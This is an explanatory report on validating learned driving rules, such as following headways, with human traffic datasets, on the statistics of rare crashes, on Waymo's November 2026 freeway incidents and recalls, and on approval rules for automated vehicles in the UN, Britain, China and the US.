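A team can test a simpler rule by fitting it at some sites and scoring it at another. With highD, the team would fit the rule at five sites, score it at the sixth, and repeat until each site has been held out once. Splitting the vehicles at random would be a much easier test, because drivers from the same road would appear in both the fitting and scoring data.

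On the curve from the NGSIM study, 95% of headways satisfy the rule that drivers keep a headway of at least 0.74 seconds. If the median headway at a new site were 1.3 seconds instead of 1.53, with the same relative spread, about 10% of drivers there would break the rule instead of 5%. In a sample of 1,000 independent drivers, chance would move the 5% by only about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the rule would have failed there.

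The pattern of errors helps explain why a learned rule fails at a new site. If nearly all drivers there follow more closely than the rule predicts, the normal gap is shorter at that site, and refitting one number may be enough. If the rule is right on average but wrong behind lorries or at low speed, it lacks a variable that matters there. The team should also score merging conflicts separately from ordinary following.

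When a learned rule does worse at a new site, the team should make two comparisons before attributing the drop to the change of location. It should match the sites for speed and traffic density. It should also fit the rule to half the drivers at the new site and score it on the other half. If this local rule also does badly, the site is hard to predict and the change of location isn't the problem.

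If a rule learned at five of the highD sites also held at the sixth, that would show only that it works elsewhere around Cologne. To support a claim about countries, the team has to leave a whole country out of the training data and have several sites in each country.

### What a recording without crashes can prove

Lu and colleagues give the distance driven in highD as 44,475 km. This agrees with the size of the dataset, since 110,000 vehicles crossing about 420 m each would cover 46,000 km. Suppose that nobody crashed in all that driving. If crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in d kilometres is e^(−λd). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

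$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{d}\approx\frac{3}{44{,}475\text{ km}}\approx\frac{1}{14{,}800\text{ km}}$$

So the highD data can rule out only rates above one crash per 14,800 km. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the human rate at about two crashes per million miles, or one per 800,000 km. The bound from highD is more than 50 times as high. Even if the drivers in highD crashed at ten times the human rate given in that paper, the recordings would more likely than not contain no crash.

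Bringing the bound down to the human rate would take 2.4 million km of driving without a crash, or 54 datasets the size of highD. Those datasets would also have to cover the relevant conditions. highD contains no night driving, so it provides no upper bound on how often people crash in the dark.

Unusual situations without a crash are just as easy to miss. If police held up traffic on a stretch of motorway once a month, 16.5 hours of filming there would have about a 2% chance of recording it.

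### A shared power law for large deviations

One way to deal with the shortage of rare events is to estimate their frequency from common ones. Drivers often brake a little harder than expected and occasionally much harder. If a known curve related the size of these deviations to their frequency, a team could measure the small ones and calculate how often large ones occur.

Chen and colleagues report such a curve. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation. They then divided each prediction error by that standard deviation. The share δ of moments with an error larger than σ standard deviations follows a shifted power law:

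$$\delta(\sigma)=\left(1+\frac{|\sigma|}{a}\right)^{1/k}$$

The positive parameter a sets the scale, and the negative parameter k determines how slowly large deviations become rare. When a is fixed at 5, the average k for human drivers is −0.21. With these values, the curve puts 3.7% of moments beyond five standard deviations and 0.5% beyond ten. A bell curve would put about one moment in 1.7 million beyond five and practically none beyond ten.

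The curve fitted human driving in Germany, China and the United States, with an average R² of 0.97. It fitted automated driving equally well, though many of the vehicles classed as autonomous were cars with adaptive cruise control. Beyond five standard deviations, the observed frequency averaged 0.88 times the curve's prediction, compared with about 71,000 times the bell curve's prediction.

If the law also holds for much rarer deviations, developers could use it to simulate traffic that brakes and swerves dangerously about as often as real traffic does, and then estimate crash rates over distances too long to film. Chen and colleagues tried this. When they used a bell curve instead, their simulated human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash, although real drivers would have had about 70. With the power law, the simulated drivers had 3.1 crashes per million miles, closer to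 the real rate of two.

That match is based on only about four crashes in 1.3 million simulated miles, a count inferred from the published test statistic, so the simulation's true crash rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 8 per million miles. The real-world crash rate also comes from an American annual report on traffic safety, whereas the simulated road was a German motorway.

The extreme tail is largely untested. A deviation that occurs in 3.7% of moments happens every few seconds, but at 30 m/s, a rate of two crashes per million miles means one crash in about 130 million steps of 0.2 seconds. The curve can't be accurate for the most extreme deviations, because it allows unlimited acceleration and tyres don't. If the predicted standard deviation were 0.2 m/s², the average curve would produce an acceleration beyond 10 m/s² every five hours. Half of these would be forward accelerations, and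 ordinary cars can't speed up that quickly.

The prediction network may also cause part of the tail. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values five or more standard deviations from its mean, but at one highD site, the published figures imply that more than 5% of sideways acceleration values are that far out. The network's standard deviations there must have been too small, which makes normal driving look extreme.

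The parameters also differ between places. In the published fits, the share of moments with a five-standard-deviation error in acceleration along the road ranges from 0.5% to 3.1% across highD's six sites. The curve may have the same shape everywhere, but a team would still have to fit its parameters locally. The team could then test the law by fitting it to moderate deviations and predicting how often much larger ones appear in a bigger dataset.

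### Waymo's freeway incidents in November 2026

A vehicle can't learn what to do when police block the road from a hard-braking curve, even a perfect one. On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280, holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a driverless Waymo car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars. Officers swerved to close it, and the car then stayed in the queue. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

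Waymo's cars had also entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9, according to the recall documents that Rivers cites. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) account, in which Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. These are apparently the November 9 cases.

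California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV said it issued the order because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too.

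Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on November 19, which seem to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall over closed freeway lanes had no final remedy yet, and Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries. The other recall concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software to address this on November 6.

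### Why the cars entered closed lanes

The available documents give no evidence that the cars had copied bad habits from human drivers. The most detailed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), contains Waymo's own account of an earlier recall for the same kind of failure. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. The report attributes the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

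Waymo's remedy in June improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. The cars returned to freeways on June 25. The events in October and November show that the remedy was not enough, but they don't show which part failed.

An earlier recall over school buses points to another possible cause. Waymo's cars stopped for buses with flashing red lights but started moving again too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features Waymo designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles. If such a feature made the cars move, engineers introduced the error themselves. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 because most of the violations came after the supposed fix.

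Waymo could narrow down why a car entered a closed lane by replaying the event in simulation with the closure correctly marked. If the simulated car stays out, the original car probably failed to recognise the closure. If it still enters, the fault lies in how the software chooses between actions. In that case alone, it would make sense to ask whether those choices came from human examples or from priorities that engineers set.

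### What human recordings could have taught

People handle traffic breaks well, even without knowing the rule. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by his first one, when patrol cars with flashing lights zigzagged across the freeway. He slowed down and stayed behind them anyway. Constraint inference could in principle learn the rule against passing, since drivers would save time by passing but don't.

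However, a recording of a traffic break contains less evidence of obedience than it seems to. If police hold back 200 cars on a four-lane freeway, only the four drivers at the front can try to pass. The other 196 are stuck behind them, so their behaviour reveals little about whether they would obey.

In construction zones, workers' vehicles sometimes drive between the cones, so software trained on positions alone could learn that entering is acceptable. At a junction where an officer directs traffic by hand, the position data leaves out the officer's gestures.

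| Situation | What recordings could teach | What the vehicle needs as an explicit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic break | How early and how gently drivers slow down | Never pass police who are holding back traffic, even on an empty shoulder |
| Closed lane | Where people change lanes and how fast they pass the cones | Stay out unless police direct traffic in or entering avoids an imminent collision |
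| Officer directing traffic | How drivers approach and set off | Keep following the last signal until a new one replaces it, even if the officer is out of sight |

An explicit rule is better for the cases in the last column because a rare mistake there can injure a worker or an officer, and a developer can't wait for enough examples. But the rule works only if the vehicle recognises the situation. A vehicle that doesn't detect a closure will enter it even if its software forbids this.

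To test such a rule, a developer should count closures instead of kilometres, since most kilometres contain none. If the fleet passes 300 different closures without entering any, the 95% upper bound on its entry rate is one per 100 closures. The closures have to be different because cars running the same software are likely to handle the same closure in the same way. If one confusing row of cones misleads seven of these cars, that counts as one failure, and if seven pass the same well-marked closure, that counts as little more than one success.

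## Getting a learned rule through vehicle approval

A headway rule is one part of the evidence for approving an automated driving system (ADS), the regulators' term for hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. No authority approves the rule by itself. In June 2026, a United Nations forum voted on the first global requirements for such systems, and Britain published draft principles that deal directly with data from human drivers.

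### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The forum approved two texts with a shared technical core because countries are party to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can decide whether to turn into national law.

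Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027, and it would enter into force on the day of adoption. It would not bind countries that object or choose not to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected start date about a month after the vote, but the treaty notice rules that out.

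Both texts require the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to comply with traffic rules. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

Neither text specifies how closely a vehicle may follow another. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" but finds no quantitative performance limits. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, management systems and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance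 and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

This lets a developer justify a headway in whatever way suits the vehicle, but two authorities could reasonably demand different evidence for the same rule. Britain raised a related problem in September 2026, when it listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

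### Competent driving and disruption of traffic

The forum's working party also wrote a guidance document and submitted it in November 2026. During drafting, Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard and allow for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes two approaches in that proposal. A manufacturer can compare its vehicle with a reference driver, such as the braking model in UN Regulation 157, or show that the vehicle behaves as a competent driver would. A revised proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats neither approach as better by default and calls for data about drivers to be selected, processed and interpreted appropriately. A developer who submitted only the average headway from highD would not meet that request.

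Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation 185 concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. Almost any merge affects somebody, so the meaning of "unreasonable" matters. In April 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which normal interaction is acceptable even if other people have to adjust their speed. Examples in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) include joining from a ramp, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn.

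In the slip road example at the start, the motorway driver slowed from 30 to 25 m/s to let the other car join. Under the proposed wording, an automated car that joined this way would not be disrupting traffic unreasonably. A developer could support that claim with recordings showing, for instance, that drivers brake no harder for its vehicle than for human drivers merging at the same ramp.

An explicit rule is likely to be easier to approve than the same habit inside an imitation network, because an assessor can read a headway rule, for example, and check whether the vehicle obeyed it. In October 2026, Japan asked the drafting group to consider whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, need their own requirements. Its concerns, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), include how hard it is to see how such a system reached a decision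 and to find the cause of a crash.

### Britain's draft safety principles

A vehicle with UN approval would still need separate authorisation in Britain (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The government published a draft with ten principles for consultation on 17 June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026).

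The draft sets the safety standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, which it treats as higher than the average because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers. An average headway from recordings therefore describes the wrong group of drivers.

The draft relies on observable behaviour. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small for statistically significant results and crash figures arrive only after the vehicles are on the road. British agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as an examiner. A headway rule may therefore be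 assessed through something like a driving test.

Principle 1 requires vehicles to use the road "in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code". For following distance, this is stricter than the law for human drivers, who commit no offence merely by leaving less than the two-second gap the Code recommends on fast roads. An automated vehicle that left a shorter gap would depart from Principle 1 as written. It would not automatically be refused approval, because the minister weighs the principles as considerations, but its developer would have to justify the gap.

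The principle also explicitly covers speed limits, without mentioning the margin of speeding that police tolerate. If the final version keeps this wording, it largely settles whether automated vehicles may speed within that margin, one of the questions the law commissions left open.

Other principles give recorded habits a role within those limits. Under Principle 5, vehicles should behave in ways that other road users understand, and recordings show what people are used to. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that vehicles that seem too cautious could provoke aggressive driving.

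### Whether highD and NGSIM satisfy Principle 10

Under Principle 10, data from human drivers should be "representative of comparable locations and circumstances" and "sufficiently representative" of British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules.

These conditions apply to human data used to judge whether a vehicle travels safely, but they don't clearly apply to training data. A developer could therefore learn a rule from German recordings, but would probably need British ones to show that a vehicle following the rule travels safely.

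| Condition | highD | NGSIM freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable location | Motorways, but all near Cologne | Two Californian freeways |
| Comparable circumstances | Dry daylight only | Congestion only, 2005 |
| British drivers | No | No |
| Unimpaired | Unknown | Unknown |
| Undistracted | Unknown | Unknown |
| Follow traffic rules | Speed and gap can be checked for a few seconds | Queues kept speeds below the limit, and position errors distort gaps |

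Neither dataset is enough. The location is the easiest problem to solve, since a team could film British motorways with the same kind of drone. The team would probably find different habits. In official figures, three quarters of British drivers in free-flowing traffic leave a gap of at least two seconds, whereas three quarters of the headways in highD's inner lane were 1.5 seconds or less. The British figure may include drivers with nobody close ahead, which would explain part of the difference.

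Drone footage can't show whether drivers were sober or attentive, and SHRP 2's in-car cameras filmed only American volunteers. How much distracted drivers affect a learned rule depends on which statistic the developer uses. Suppose 5% of drivers are distracted and follow at 0.9 seconds, while the rest average 1.7. Including the distracted drivers lowers the average only to 1.66 seconds. But if the developer uses the shortest 5% of headways to set the limit of acceptable driving, that limit could be based almost entirely on distracted drivers.

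Selecting law-abiding drivers by their headways would be circular, as it would have been in the Ann Arbor project. On the NGSIM study's headway curve, keeping only the 27% of headways that are two seconds or longer raises the average from 1.68 to 2.7 seconds. The team could instead select drivers who obey the speed limit, but many of them would still follow at less than the two seconds set by the Highway Code.

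Principles 1 and 10 together mean that recordings can have little influence on the minimum headway. Recordings are more useful for details that the Code does not specify, such as how quickly to drop back after another car cuts in.

### Testing and enforcement in China and the United States

China tests compliance with traffic law more directly. In September 2025, a research institute under its Ministry of Public Security presented a method that divides driving into 12 core tasks and checks them against 398 criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) reports that the tests combine simulation, closed tracks and real roads. China was already using them in a pilot of Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves in some conditions but can prompt a person to take over.

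China also plans a mandatory national standard, which was awaiting approval in June 2026. According to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), the standard covers the core of the UN text and adds standardised test scenarios and more detailed requirements for Level 3 and for Level 4, where the vehicle no longer needs a person to take over.

Fixed criteria give a developer a clearer target than a safety case does. But writing each criterion means turning legal wording into something measurable, which raises the same problems researchers met when they formalised German law. For example, a distance check without an exception for cut-ins would fail a vehicle for another driver's manoeuvre. A vehicle could also pass every legal check and still merge in a way that people find hard to predict.

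The United States has no comparable federal approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal safety standard for automated driving was in force in May 2026. Federal law also requires those standards to be specific and objective, which a flexible safety case is not. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

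In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft UN text, including on conflicts with American standards. In July, the agency began updating its voluntary guidance and asked for comments over the following year. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and compliance with the laws of different states. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

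For now, American regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, as with the recall of Tesla's rolling-stop feature. States can also restrict vehicles, as California's DMV did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 California law, police can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. A notice for tailgating would depend on an officer's judgement, because California requires only a "reasonable and prudent" distance.

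### A driving test built on human data

Testers can also use recordings of human traffic to decide how hard a test should be. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried out a two-part assessment that outside testers could run without access to a vehicle's software.

The first resembles a human driving test and covers 14 situations. For cut-ins, the researchers extracted 11,701 examples from the Argoverse 2 dataset. They varied the distance and speed difference between the two cars, and calculated how hard the tested vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision. A case is high-risk if the required braking is in the hardest 1% of human braking in cut-ins, and medium-risk if it is in the rest of the hardest 10%. The researchers left out cases that would require harder braking than any person managed.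 They ran each case three times, and the vehicle failed the situation if it collided even once.

The second part simulates whole trips through the streets of Mcity, a test track in Ann Arbor. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan crash records. Waiting for such rare crashes would take too long, so the software makes dangerous manoeuvres more common and gives the resulting crashes less weight. If a dangerous cut-in normally happens once in 10,000 encounters and the software makes it happen once in 10, each resulting crash counts as one thousandth of a crash.

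The researchers applied both parts to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of the 14 situations.

| Situation | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 0% | Pass |
| Following another car | 0% | Pass |
| Unprotected left turn | 2.6% | Fail |
| Oncoming car enters the lane | 71% | Fail |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail |

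In the simulated trips, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. In the tests, it also stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

The system passed both situations, but it overreacted in 81% of the cut-in runs and was more cautious than normal in nearly all of the following runs. A developer could pass both by leaving far too much room, so an authority that cares about traffic disruption should look at these behaviour scores as well as the collisions. The cut-in test also had only 36 cases. Even with no failures, and assuming the cases were independent, the true failure rate on similar cases could be as high as 8%.

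The team also tested two real cars on the track. A Tesla Model 3 with a 2024 version of Full Self-Driving passed both of its tests, one with another vehicle and one with a vulnerable road user. A Lincoln running Autoware did not do enough to avoid dangerous situations. These runs showed that the method works outside simulation, but there were too few to rank the two systems.

Using human data this way avoids some of the problem with copying, because the recordings define how demanding a cut-in is and the vehicle has to avoid the collision in its own way. A British authority would still need to recalibrate the test with British data, since Argoverse 2 covers American cities and the crash records come from Michigan.

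### The evidence file for a headway rule

Suppose a developer wants British authorisation for a car that follows a learned rule on dry motorways. The car must keep a gap of at least two seconds, and if another car cuts in, it must drive slightly slower than that car until the gap is restored. The two seconds come from the Highway Code. The developer learns from recordings how much slower than the other car people drive after a cut-in, which is 2 m/s in this invented example.

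| Item | What the file needs | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Cut-ins on British motorways, with known position errors | No, only foreign recordings |
| Driver selection | Evidence that the drivers were sober, attentive and law-abiding | Only in part |
| Legal check | Comparison with traffic law and the Highway Code | Yes |
| Safety margin | Measured reaction time and braking, with assumptions about other vehicles | Yes, except for how hard others can brake |
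| Unseen sites | Results on British roads that the developer did not use for fitting | No |
| Monitoring in service | A plan, and later results from the fleet | Plan only |

**Data source.** highD could provide a first estimate, but in many cut-ins its vehicles leave the frame before the recovery is complete. SWIFTraj uses a swarm of drones to film longer stretches of road, though not in Britain. The file should also state the smoothing method and show that the 2 m/s figure hardly changes with a different smoothing width.

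The developer can exclude drivers who were speeding and check whether the estimate changes. It can't exclude distracted drivers from drone footage, so it should state this in the file and show how much those drivers could affect the estimate.

The learned response agrees with rule 168 of the Highway Code, under which drivers should drop back to a two-second gap when someone overtakes and pulls in ahead. The vehicle needs at least twice that gap on a wet road, so the file must also show that the vehicle can detect rain and standing water.

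**Safety margin.** At 70 mph (31.3 m/s), a two-second gap is 63 m. Suppose another car cuts in 31 m ahead at the same speed. If the automated car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and the other car can brake at 8 m/s², the stopping-distance formula gives a minimum gap of 36 m, so the actual gap is 5 m too short. Slowing by 2 m/s reduces the minimum to 25 m. At a gentle deceleration of 1 m/s², this takes two seconds, by which time the gap has grown to 33 m. The car is then safe under these assumptions, although it needs about 17 seconds in total to restore the 63 m gap.

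If the car ahead can brake at 12 m/s², the automated car needs 45 m and remains too close for about eight seconds. The developer can measure its own vehicle's brakes but has to assume a value for other vehicles. It should therefore report both results in the file and explain why it considers one reasonable. If the assessor disagrees, the vehicle can slow down more sharply after a cut-in, although this is worse for the drivers behind.

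The developer should finalize the rule and the pass mark before testing at new sites. If the rule passes at six randomly chosen sites, it could still fail at up to 39% of similar sites, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, the rule must pass at all of 59 randomly chosen sites. The sites should differ in traffic, gradient and distance from junctions, because cut-ins near an exit may be more abrupt.

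Once in service, the vehicles can record the gap after each cut-in, how long they take to restore it, and how often drivers behind them brake hard. The file should specify in advance which results would make the developer change the rule.

Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 helps to choose these measures. It tested how well different indicators separate crashes from normal driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP 2. In GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. A score of 0.883 means the indicator would rank a random crash as riskier than a random piece of normal driving 88% of the time. But crashes are so rare that most alarms from such an indicator would still come from normal driving, so it is better for spotting trends across a fleet than for judging single events. Distance shrinks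 as a rear-end crash unfolds, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the indicator gives early warning.

The data source and driver selection are the hardest items to complete, and a developer could work on both at once. It could film a British motorway with drones while volunteers drive the same road in cars with cameras that track their gaze. If the attentive volunteers respond to cut-ins as the other drivers in the drone footage do, the developer could reasonably argue that the footage is "sufficiently representative". If the volunteers drop back sooner, the developer should use their response instead.
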